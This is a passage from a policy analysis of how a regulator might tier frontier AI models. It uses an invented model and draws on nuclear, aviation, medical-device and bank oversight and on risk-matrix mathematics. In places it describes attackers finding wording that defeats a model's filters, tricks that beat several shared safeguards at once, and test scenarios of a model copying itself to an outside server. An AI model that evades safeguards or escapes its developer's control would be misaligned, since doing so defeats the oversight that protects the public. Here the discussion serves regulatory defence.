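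The FAA's 2024 guidance follows an instruction from Congress to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times. An AI agency would likewise need evidence of how human supervisors respond. If Tern gets a lower mark because an operator at the power company should notice when it goes wrong, somebody needs to test that with a real operator, at night, with the usual number of other alerts on the screen. If Northmere later gives Tern new tools, the agency should reassess the mark from scratch.

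### Process plants and medical devices

Engineers at chemical plants and refineries rate safety functions as well as hazards. Under IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, they assign one of four safety integrity levels (SILs) to each safety function, such as a valve that cuts off the flow when pressure gets too high. A SIL 1 function fails between one time in 10 and one time in 100 when it is needed. The range drops tenfold with each level, so a SIL 4 function fails between one time in 10,000 and one in 100,000. For functions that work continuously, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ for SIL 1 and from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ for SIL 4.

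Suppose the pressure in a tank would reach bursting point once in 10 years, and the company will tolerate one burst in 20,000 years. The valve may fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which puts it in SIL 3. The plant's own engineers usually do this calculation. A higher level requires stricter design methods, more backup equipment and a more independent assessor, who must come from a separate organisation at SIL 4.

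Northmere's filters stop nine attempts in ten, so they fail one time in ten and just miss SIL 1. Even that comparison overstates the filters' reliability, because attackers search for weaknesses and the pressure in a tank does not. An attacker who finds wording that gets past a filter can use it again and tell other people.

Medical device classes have no numerical cut-offs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigns types of device to three classes according to their intended use and how much control it thinks they need to be reasonably safe and effective. Makers of Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, usually only have to follow general rules on registration, labelling and manufacturing. Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, must also meet requirements specific to their type, and the maker usually has to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already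 on the market. A Class III device, such as a pacemaker, generally needs FDA approval based on evidence that that particular device is safe and works.

A new device with no equivalent on the market starts in Class III, and its maker can ask the FDA to move it down. An AI agency could adopt this default without any data. Tern would begin in the top tier, and Northmere would have to produce the evidence for a lower one. This would be expensive for developers of harmless models, so the agency would need a quick way to move those models to a lower tier.

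The FDA's other methods are harder to apply to AI. A device maker states an intended use, but the same copy of Tern can draft letters for a clinic and run a control room. Substantial equivalence is also a risky shortcut, because a new version of Tern might match the old one on all the agency's tests yet have a dangerous new skill that none of them covers.

### Nuclear plants

All 95 commercial reactors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees could melt down, so the NRC rates them by how far their operators' mistakes have reduced the safety margin. Its rating programme, the Reactor Oversight Process, combines figures from the operators with findings from inspectors.

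Operators report performance figures every quarter, as the NRC's *ROP Framework* explains. One is the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of running. Inspectors check that the figures are accurate and examine areas the figures do not cover. Each figure and each inspection finding gets a colour. For findings about reactor equipment, the colour depends on how much the operator's failing increased the estimated frequency of core damage, or of a large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactivity before people nearby can leave. The cut-offs below are from the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), and the last column shows where a single finding puts the plant.

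| Colour | Added core-damage frequency per year | Added large-early-release frequency per year | Column of the Action Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 10⁻⁶ | Up to 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| White | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| Yellow | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 |
| Red | Above 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁵ | 4 |

In an invented example, a reactor has a core-damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and losing a backup pump raises it to 2 × 10⁻⁴. If poor maintenance disables the pump for 15 days, the increase averaged over the year is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ × 15/365 = 7.4 × 10⁻⁶, and the finding is White. If the pump is disabled for 30 days, the increase is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the finding is Yellow. The NRC counts repair time as part of the outage, so a slow repair can change the colour.

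In 2026, the NRC issued a finding about a pump that supplies emergency cooling water at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina. An inspection from November 2025 to March 2026 found that the plant's owner, Dominion Energy, had failed since 2017 to plan or carry out preventive maintenance with written instructions on the linkage of a valve that controls the pump. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer* gives the history.

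Under the NRC's procedure, an inspector first decides whether a problem is more than minor and whether it is clearly Green. If the problem may be worse than Green, specialists estimate the added risk and a review panel chooses a preliminary colour. The NRC aims to issue the final colour within 255 days of identifying the problem. At V.C. Summer, it issued a final White on 29 June, no more than about 240 days after the inspection began.

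The colour put the plant in Column 2 of the Action Matrix, a chart that fixes in advance what the operator and the regulator must do. Dominion has to find the cause and correct it, and NRC inspectors then check its work in an extra inspection. The plant stays in Column 2 until the inspectors are satisfied. Dominion had 30 days to appeal, but under the assessment manual (NRC, 2026), a finding under appeal still counts until the NRC notifies the operator of a change. If a bad figure returns to Green before the extra inspection, the NRC opens a substitute finding in the old colour, so an operator can't just wait for the figure to improve.

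Dominion had more success contesting an earlier colour rating at the same plant. In October 2023 the NRC proposed a Yellow finding over cracks in the fuel line of a backup diesel generator, which had appeared at least five times in two decades. The company showed that the generator could still run for six hours in an emergency, and the NRC reduced the finding to White, according to AP's *South Carolina Nuclear Plant's Cracked Pipes Get Downgraded Warning From Nuclear Officials*. The NRC's regional administrator still asked for "continuous vigilance and improvement" in how the plant corrects its problems, according to Nuclear News' *Summer's inoperable diesel leads to NRC safety finding* (2024). The two sides could settle the dispute with a test because they agreed on what the generator was for and how long it had to run.

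The NRC grades some findings without a core-damage estimate. In 2025 it found that the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee had not dealt properly with broken loudspeakers in its public address system. The finding was White because the plant had lost a function that its emergency planning requires, according to the letter in *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant, Units 1 and 2*. An AI agency could grade many failings this way. If nobody answers Northmere's emergency contact number for stolen weights, the agency can tell that a required safeguard is missing without estimating a probability.

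Oversight gets stricter in each later column of the Action Matrix. In Column 3, the NRC assesses for itself how far the problem extends. Two Yellows or one Red put a plant in Column 4, where an outside party assesses the operator's safety culture and the operator is expected to explain its plans to the commissioners within about six months. The operator must then fulfil a list of written commitments before the plant can leave Column 4. In Column 5, the NRC orders the plant to shut down.

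The NRC changed the conditions for entering Columns 2, 3 and 4 in May 2026 (*Change Notice 26-022*, 2026), so older descriptions of the system are out of date. A White finding that the operator discovered itself no longer moves a plant out of Column 1. This rewards operators for looking for problems, and an AI agency should consider something similar for developers that report their own failures. But the revised text also sets no number of White findings that would move a plant to Column 3. V.C. Summer had already received a violation over another part of the same pump, and the NRC had finished the extra inspection for that violation only in early June. The NRC does expect an operator with several White findings in one area to look for a common cause, which is useful but milder than a move to Column 3.

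For 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the top category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that the other five were in the second category and none was in the three worse ones. Because almost every reactor gets the top grade, the scale is not much use for comparing operators, but the NRC can use it to decide where to send extra inspectors. Even the best plants receive thousands of hours of routine inspection, because a reactor is hazardous even when it is well run. By the same logic, a good company rating should never excuse Northmere from the basic inspections that Tern's hazard calls for.

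### Banks

Under the CAMELS system, US bank examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They then choose an overall rating on the same scale, using their judgment instead of an average. The ratings are confidential. An overall 3 brings closer supervision and can restrict a bank's expansion, while a 4 or 5 usually leads to formal enforcement and puts the bank on the official list of problem banks.

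A separate rule also sets fixed cut-offs for capital. If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to take it over. Fixed cut-offs are quick to apply, but they encourage banks to adjust their balance sheets around reporting dates.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, and seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of the bank. Examiners had rated the bank's overall condition satisfactory while its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021. In August 2022 they lowered its management rating to 3 and judged its parent company's governance and controls deficient. They also planned to downgrade its rating for interest-rate risk, which was central to its collapse, but the bank failed first. By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. Depositors withdrew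 more than $40 billion on its last full day of business.

Boeing's classification of MCAS hid the danger from the people who might have analysed it. The bank's examiners had seen much of the danger but were slow to lower the ratings and force the bank to act. An AI agency could reduce this delay by setting a deadline for each finding and automatically moving the company to a worse class if it misses the deadline, unless a named official signs a reason for waiting. The case for keeping ratings confidential is also weaker for AI. A published bad rating can start a run on a bank, but Northmere has no depositors, and its customers would benefit from knowing its rating.

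### Failure data

Aviation and nuclear regulators can use numerical cut-offs because they have counted failures for decades. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC set the boundary between Green and White for its performance figures at the level that 95 percent of reactors had historically outperformed. No agency has years of records from a hundred similar frontier models, and a boundary based on last year's models might be useless for this year's.

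Very few nuclear meltdowns have happened, so engineers estimate their probability from more common failures. They count broken pumps, stuck valves and operators' errors, and combine them in a model of how a meltdown could happen. An AI agency could begin collecting the equivalents now, such as how often filters miss a prohibited request, how often monitoring software fails to detect a known attack, and how long staff take to respond to an alert. These measurements would help the agency compare safeguards, even if nobody could yet combine them into an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

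Hacking is probably the best place for an agency to start calibrating its estimates. Caputo and colleagues expect AI systems to cause small cyber incidents before large ones, because weak targets fall before well-defended ones, and existing reporting systems will record many of the attacks. But this argument depends on abilities improving gradually. A new model that is far better than its predecessor might attack a well-defended target before the agency has learned much from attacks on weak ones.

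For certain performance figures, the NRC set no boundary between White and Yellow, or between Yellow and Red, because it could not connect the figures directly to data on risk, according to its inspection manual. An AI agency should be equally willing to leave a cut-off blank when it cannot make that connection. Doing so would be more honest than copying 10⁻⁹ from aviation, and it would show researchers where more work is needed.

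### A stable object and known routes to harm

An aircraft's approval covers a particular design, built and maintained in an approved way. Unlike aircraft of the same type, which differ slightly, copies of Tern's weights can be identical, so an inspector can confirm in minutes that a company is running the version the agency tested.

The weights only partly determine Tern's behaviour. Northmere and its customers can change its instructions or connect it to new software without changing the weights. The agency could approve a complete configuration, including the tools and permissions, and treat any change to it as a modification that needs review. That should work reasonably well for a control room, but it would be impractical for a general-purpose chatbot whose users connect it to something new every day.

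Nuclear engineers also know in some detail how a reactor accident develops. Most of the worst accidents involve damage to the core, so the frequency of core damage can summarise the effects of a failed pump, a broken diesel generator or a badly trained crew. AI has no known common stage of this kind. Locking a hospital's records, helping someone make a pathogen and escaping a developer's control require different abilities and fail for different reasons, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others. A model could therefore need a separate colour for each route, and a combined frequency would imply more knowledge than anyone has.

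Even along a known route, multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards can dangerously understate the risk. Suppose Tern has an input filter, an output filter and trained refusals, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures were independent, an attack would succeed one time in a thousand. But if one attack in fifty uses a trick that defeats all three, the success rate is at least one in fifty, or twenty times that estimate. Aircraft engineers have long looked for such common causes. AI safeguards often depend on similar models with similar training, which is a good reason to assume they share weaknesses until somebody shows otherwise.

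### Inspectors on site

US nuclear plants typically have two resident NRC inspectors each, according to *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026). In March the NRC was proposing to cut its annual inspection hours by 40 percent, though officials said this would not affect the resident inspectors. An NRC staff member told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed.

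Resident inspection needs no failure statistics, so an AI agency could adopt it as soon as a law gave it access. Placing two inspectors at each of eight developers would take sixteen people, which is small for a government programme but is 40 percent of the forty technical staff in the earlier example. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Public vs Private Bodies*, as a rough first approximation, that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees.

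Stein and colleagues compared nine American auditing regimes. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it, whereas private auditors do much of this work for radio equipment. Public bodies tend to do more of the work themselves when the information is sensitive, checking a company's claims is expensive, and the risks are uncertain and could harm outsiders. Frontier AI has all of these features. The study did not measure which regimes prevent more accidents, so it supports using government inspectors for AI mainly by analogy.

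A resident inspector at a nuclear plant also has a detailed description of normal operation, which a resident at Northmere would lack. The reactor inspector knows how fast a valve should close, but someone watching a training run may see a strange result and have no standard for deciding whether it is dangerous. The first AI residents would be most useful for checking simpler things, such as who copied the model weights, whether the company ran the tests it promised, and whether managers overruled staff who objected to the results.

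### The power to stop

The NRC can put a plant in Column 5 when it no longer has reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public. Repeated serious violations, or managers who keep failing to fix known problems, can be enough, and the NRC doesn't have to show that an accident is close. The plant must then stay shut until the commissioners and its managers have discussed what must change.

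The FRONTIER Act as introduced takes nearly the opposite approach by tying a final suspension to imminent catastrophic risk. A company with leaking weights and falsified test records could keep operating if officials could not connect those failings to a particular catastrophe. The nuclear standard transfers to AI better than any of the numbers do because it depends on evidence about a company's conduct, which inspectors already know how to collect. It also leaves officials more discretion, which makes published criteria and a quick appeal more important.

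A power like this works best under a licence, such as the MONITOR Act would require, because the operator then has to keep meeting the conditions for permission to run. The NRC also knows where a reactor is when it orders a shutdown, a practical advantage that no statute can give an AI agency.

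## Turning criteria into a tier

The NRC can give a broken pump a colour because its specialists can express the failure as an increase in core-damage frequency. Tern's marks of 3 for capacity for harm, 2 for autonomy and 2 for self-modification have no common unit, so the agency needed a rule for turning them into a tier, and it chose to take the highest mark. Published scales for AI use other rules, and some don't combine their criteria at all.

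### The published scales

*Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools*, published by the Future of Life Institute in February 2025, proposes five tiers, RT0 to RT4. An assessor decides whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and the number of strong criteria gives the tier, from RT0 for none to RT3 for all three. Strong autonomy means performing many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Strong generality means having a wide range of uses, including tasks the system wasn't specifically trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. RT4 depends only on the amount of computing.

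| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three criteria | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| RT2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Official approval of an assessment that puts a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
| RT3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Official certification of a formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
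| RT4 | Over 10²⁷ operations in training, or over 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

The institute puts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, in RT1 because it beats every human at one narrow task but is neither general nor autonomous. It puts OpenAI's o3 in RT2. Tern would probably reach RT3, since it can finish day-long software jobs by itself. Northmere would then need a mathematical proof that Tern is controllable. The institute calls today's systems "unverifiable black-box neural networks", so RT3 would effectively ban models like Tern until AI learns to write software that people can verify, as the institute hopes it will.

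None of the institute's three criteria measures how much harm a system could do. A tool that designed pathogens better than any scientist, but did nothing else and acted only on request, would be strong only in intelligence. It would be in RT1, the same tier as AlphaFold, and its developer could train it without telling anyone.

Stanford Law School's *AI Classification*, which updates a 2012 scheme, sorts systems by their features. A Level A system answers queries using internal data, a Level B system also uses outside data such as the internet, and a Level C system does this with minimal human intervention. Level D adds long-term autonomy, self-replication, recursive self-improvement, imitation of human action and greater-than-human intelligence. A permit is unnecessary for Level A, optional for Level B, either optional or mandatory for Level C, and mandatory for Level D.

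Level D includes two of the agency's three criteria, but the scheme doesn't make clear whether a system needs one or all of the listed features to qualify. If Tern could work alone for weeks but not copy itself, one assessor might put it in Level C and another in Level D, and both could defend the choice.

Both scales rate hazard, because they classify a system by what it can do, regardless of filters or identity checks. The Future of Life Institute considers risk only after classification, in what it requires the developer of an RT2 system to show.

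OpenAI's High and Critical levels also start from hazard. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework applies them separately to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it could significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm, and Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By that standard, Tern's $500 million hospital shutdown would count only if it killed or gravely injured thousands. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too, so OpenAI must judge the residual risk before it can proceed.

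Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) once described both models and their protections. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the company has used the term only for the sets of safeguards it currently has in place. "ASL-3" therefore describes how Anthropic protects a model, not how dangerous the model is.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four separate danger thresholds, each with its own safeguards. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers systems that can automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as weapons and AI.

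Most of these thresholds are based on a model's abilities, so they measure hazard. The sabotage threshold also depends on how heavily people rely on a system and what it can access, so the same model might cross it inside Anthropic but not at a clinic. The company rates risk separately, in reports every three to six months on the "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations".

Neither company combines its categories into an overall tier. An agency could also skip the overall tier and attach duties to each criterion, so that a high harm mark for hacking led directly to restrictions on hacking. But if it can fully inspect only sixteen of sixty models, it still has to decide whether to inspect a model that is very dangerous in one way before one that is moderately dangerous in three.

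### Combining the marks

Suppose the agency scores each criterion from 0 to 4. System A gets 4 for harm, 1 for autonomy and 1 for self-modification. It could help cause a catastrophe, but only with a person directing almost every step. System B gets 2 on all three criteria.

The simplest method is a weighted sum. With equal weights, A and B tie at 6. If harm counts double, A leads by 10 to 8. If autonomy counts double instead, B leads by 8 to 7. By using equal weights, the agency assumes that a fall of two steps in harm exactly offsets a rise of one step in autonomy and one in self-modification, anywhere on the scale. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post about the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard's criticism of such methods, points out that both the scores and the weights can be highly subjective.

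Multiplying the marks puts B first, by 8 to 4. Multiplication is right for quantities that actually multiply, such as the chance of an accident and the damage it would do. It also requires that a mark of 0 mean none at all. A system with 4 for harm, 4 for autonomy and 0 for self-modification would score 0, the same as a spellchecker.

Taking the highest mark puts A first, by 4 to 2. This rule is sensible when one bad property is enough to cause a catastrophe, because low marks elsewhere can't cancel it out. But it gives a 3 for harm the same tier as a 3 for autonomy, even if they call for different responses. Combinations of high marks also make no difference, so a system with three 3s gets the same tier as one with a 3 and two 0s, although the first could do its damage unattended and help build its successor.

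The Future of Life Institute counts how many criteria a system passes, so barely passing a criterion counts the same as scoring far above the pass mark. If the pass mark is 2, B passes three criteria and A passes one, but if it is 3, B passes none and A still passes one.

A likelihood-severity matrix is a grid with the chance of a harm on one axis and its size on the other, and a rating in each cell. In an example from Caputo and colleagues, an 85 percent chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1 percent chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, but 95 percent and 5 percent chances of the same harms might both be unacceptable. To use a matrix for A and B, the agency would have to turn autonomy and self-modification into estimates of likelihood. Treating them this way fits their role better than adding them to harm, but nobody knows how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when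 autonomy rises from 1 to 2.

The expected-harm method replaces the grid with the sum of the expected losses from every harm, each calculated as for Tern's hospital shutdown. It assumes that someone can estimate the chances and the losses. It also treats a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people as just as bad as one certain death. Many people would pay more to prevent the first, and an agency that agrees with them should decide in advance how much extra weight to give very large harms.

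### Why the labels change the answer

The marks from 0 to 4 are ordinal, so they give only an order. A 4 is worse than a 3, but the gap between them might be ten times the gap between 1 and 2.

Any other set of labels in the same order would therefore carry the same information. If the agency renames the steps 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, A's marks become 16, 2 and 2, and B's become 4, 4 and 4, though neither the systems nor the assessors' judgments of them have changed.

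| Rule | A, old labels | B, old labels | A, new labels | B, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 6 | 20 | 12 |
| Product | 4 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Highest mark | 4 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Criteria at or above the old step 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The sums now favour A instead of tying, and the products tie instead of favouring B. If the steps are instead labelled 0, 1, 5, 6 and 7, the sum favours B by 15 to 9. A sum or product of ordinal marks has no fixed meaning, because it depends on labels that somebody chose for convenience.

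The products tie because each new label is 2 raised to the power of the old one, so multiplying the new labels is equivalent to adding the old ones. Both systems had a sum of 6, and 2⁶ is 64. An agency's choice between adding and multiplying is therefore partly a choice about how to number the steps.

The relabelling doesn't change the results of the highest mark or the count, because both use only the order. They can still give the wrong tier. The highest mark would do so if the agency had defined a 3 more strictly for autonomy than for harm. One way to prevent this is to base the marks on the duties in each tier. If Tier 3 requires an outside audit and vetted customers, the agency should define a 3 on each criterion as the point at which a system needs those protections.

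Ranking A and B by expected deaths requires actual probabilities and death counts, which the marks don't include. Suppose B could kill 100 people and is fifty times as likely as A to cause its disaster. The same marks then fit either ranking, depending on how many more deaths each step in harm represents. If each step means ten times as many deaths, A, which is two steps higher, could kill 10,000 people and has twice B's expected deaths. If each step means only three times as many, A could kill 900 people, and B has more than five times A's expected deaths.

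Ratings in words raise a similar problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (goals their developer did not intend) that the company has failed to notice. It supports this with four claims, each of which calls such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". As with Tern's filters and trained refusals, the four together are much stronger than any one of them only if they don't share a weakness.

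### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Organisations use risk matrices to assess risks ranging from terrorism to highway construction, and national and international standards have encouraged the practice. But Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions, so he examined their mathematics (*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, 2008).

He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than a tenth. One reason is that very different risks share a cell. If a cell covers chances from 1 to 10 percent and losses from $100 million to $1 billion, the expected loss can be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million.

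A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the worse rating. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the agency divides each scale at 0.5. A hazard is green if it is low on both, yellow if it is high on one, and red if it is high on both. A hazard with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 has an expected harm of 0.14 and is green. Another, with likelihood 0.6 and severity 0.15, has an expected harm of only 0.09 but is yellow.

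These errors are most damaging when more severe harms tend to be less likely. If the likelihood and severity of every hazard in the example add up to 0.75, every yellow hazard poses less risk than every green one. An agency that inspected the yellow hazards first would do worse than one that chose at random. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. AI harms may well follow this pattern, since small frauds are common and nobody has yet seen a catastrophe.

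*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a matrix ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order. The paper proposes replacing matrices with a quantitative tool based on attack trees, which lay out the steps an attacker could take to reach a goal. This would help an AI agency only to the extent that someone could estimate the probability of each step.

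Cox also proved a theorem about when a matrix's colours can agree with the underlying numbers. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains it for project managers. At a minimum, Cox requires every red risk to be larger than every green one. If the scales are also evenly divided and two other reasonable conditions hold, every cell in the lowest row and the lowest column must be green, because each of those cells contains some risks close to zero.

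A likelihood scale with five equal steps is awkward for rare catastrophes because the lowest step covers everything from 0 to 20 percent. The 2 percent yearly chance of someone using Tern to shut down a region's hospitals would be green, and so would a 2 percent chance of something a thousand times worse. Tenfold steps, like those in aviation and nuclear power, would separate 2 percent from 0.002 percent, but the agency would need evidence good enough to tell the two apart.

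Cox found that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings because they must use their own judgment to put an uncertain outcome into a single severity class. If an attack on a hospital would probably harm nobody but could kill hundreds, one assessor may rate its severity by the probable result and another by the worst one.

### The defence of matrices

People who use matrices accept much of this. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, agrees that matrices can produce misleading ratings when users are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. But he defends them as a way to keep a workshop on track, set priorities with some consistency and show complicated data at a glance.

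Talbot also argues that the critics' findings are mostly valid within the scope of their studies, but that the studies examine poorly defined matrices without considering the information people put into them. He compares this to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which doesn't show how people use the drug. In a workshop, an engineer who knows the plant can object when the grid ranks a trivial leak above a serious one.

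That is a fair defence of a matrix as a screening tool, but it is based mainly on professional experience and doesn't show that groups decide better with a matrix than without one. It also depends on somebody being free to overrule the result. An agency could reasonably use a matrix to help choose its sixteen full inspections if a senior inspector could change the list. The case for using one to decide whether Northmere may release Tern is much weaker, because a legal tier is meant to be hard for officials and companies to set aside.

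A grid is easier to defend if someone has thought through the decision in each cell instead of calculating it. NTIA's *Appendix*, from a US Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications policy, gives a sample grid for the risk that AI helps someone make a weapon. One axis is the least expertise a person using the model would need, from a specialised doctorate to an average adult's knowledge. The other is how hard the materials are to get, from those sold by heavily regulated suppliers to those sold in local shops.

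Each cell lists possible responses. If a person would need a doctorate and materials from a heavily regulated supplier, the government does nothing. If someone with a master's degree could use materials from a specialist supplier with no legal restrictions, it considers limiting access to certain models or to the materials. NTIA offers the grid to illustrate the process and does not recommend these particular responses.

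An AI agency could write its tiers in the same way. Three criteria with five steps each give 125 combinations, but a few sentences would cover most of them. The agency might keep the highest-mark rule and add that a system with at least 3 on all three criteria goes into Tier 4. That would put A in Tier 4 and B in Tier 2, and leave Tern in Tier 3. The agency could check that a higher mark never leads to a lower tier, and the tiers would be the same whatever numbers it gave the steps.

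### Written anchors

Any of these methods will fail if two assessors mean different things by a 3. Each score needs an anchor, a written description of the evidence required for that score. "Moderately autonomous" is a poor anchor. A better one for a 2 would be that the system, without human help, completes at least half of a fixed set of software jobs that each take a skilled engineer a day.

For dangers that are hard to describe with a success rate, Caputo and colleagues suggest choosing a few representative scenarios. A system that can carry out a whole scenario goes into the top tier, and one that manages only part of it goes into a lower tier. For loss of control, the agency might list the stages by which a model could copy itself to an outside server and keep running, then base the tier on how many stages the model completes in a test.

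An anchor must also specify what the agency is rating. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold for automated research is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. The next day, it reported in a share-sale filing that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models.

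Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But an agency that based a tier on that threshold would need to know whether to restrict Mythos 5.2, inspect Anthropic's laboratories or wait for the next model.

Even a numerical threshold can leave a case unresolved. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations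 still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it.

Nobody can measure the pace of research accurately enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Caputo and colleagues therefore propose safety buffers, where the agency applies the stricter tier somewhat below the threshold. The margin is wider where measurement is poor and in the higher tiers. With a 20 percent buffer, the duties would begin at 1.6 instead of 2, so it would not matter whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2. Companies would argue about 1.6 instead, but a mistake there would be less dangerous.

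### Missing evidence

Northmere might send the agency no results for self-modification. If the agency treated the missing mark as a 0, the sum of Tern's marks would fall from 7 to 5, and Northmere would benefit from not testing. If the agency averaged only the marks it had, developers could improve their average by leaving out their worst marks. Under the highest-mark rule, the agency could miss a 4.

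A safer rule is to record every mark that the evidence allows and set the tier by the worst of them. With no evidence, Tern would go into the top tier, just as the FDA puts new kinds of device in its top class by default. A set of short tests that rule out the highest marks could quickly move harmless models to a lower tier. For example, a model that can't fix a simple error in a training program shouldn't get a 4 for self-modification.

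The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep a model under its lower set of safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so doubt counted in favour of more protection. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

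More testing doesn't always settle whether a model's risk is low or high. Explaining its rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish.

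Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in these uncertain cases, and found that its uncertainty made a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act. An agency would have the same difficulty defending a tier in court, so it should record whether a mark of 3 means "demonstrated" or "not ruled out". Both can justify precautions, but a developer can get a "not ruled out" mark lowered by producing better evidence, while a "demonstrated" mark should stay until the model changes.

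### Safeguards

The agency should give all three marks with the safeguards off, then count the safeguards once, at a stated later step. Otherwise it could easily credit Northmere twice for the same filters. For example, an assessor might put the filtered 0.2 percent chance of a hospital shutdown into a matrix, and a colleague might then lower the tier because Tern has good filters.

The agency should also credit a safeguard only against the harms it affects. Tern's filters stop many customers who ask for help with an attack, but they don't prevent a mistake that Tern makes by itself overnight in a power company's control room. If the rules take one tier off for "strong safeguards", the filters loosen the restrictions for both risks, attacks and mistakes. The agency should instead reassess each route to harm with its own safeguards in place and base the residual tier on the route that is still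 the most dangerous.

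## Measuring capacity for harm

Tern got a 3 for capacity for harm because it locked the patient records in a practice network. That result shows what Tern can do in such a network, but not how many real patients are in danger. To estimate that, the agency would need to know how much Tern would help an actual attacker, how many people would attempt an attack, and how much damage each successful attack would do.

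### From a test score to a harm estimate

The estimate has four links. Researchers can measure the first two at least partly, but they mostly have to rely on judgment for the other two.

| Link | Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the model do by itself? | Tests on a screen or in a simulated network |
| Uplift | How much more can people do with the model than without it? | Trials in which volunteers do safer substitute tasks |
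| Attempts | Who would try to cause harm, how often and with what skills? | Judgment by experts and intelligence services |
| Damage | How many people would one success kill or injure? | Judgment, with some help from past cases and simulations |

Uplift trials have been rare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial for only one, Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only the internet, while others also had Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Such a trial measures how well people plan, but a good plan can still fail in the laboratory.

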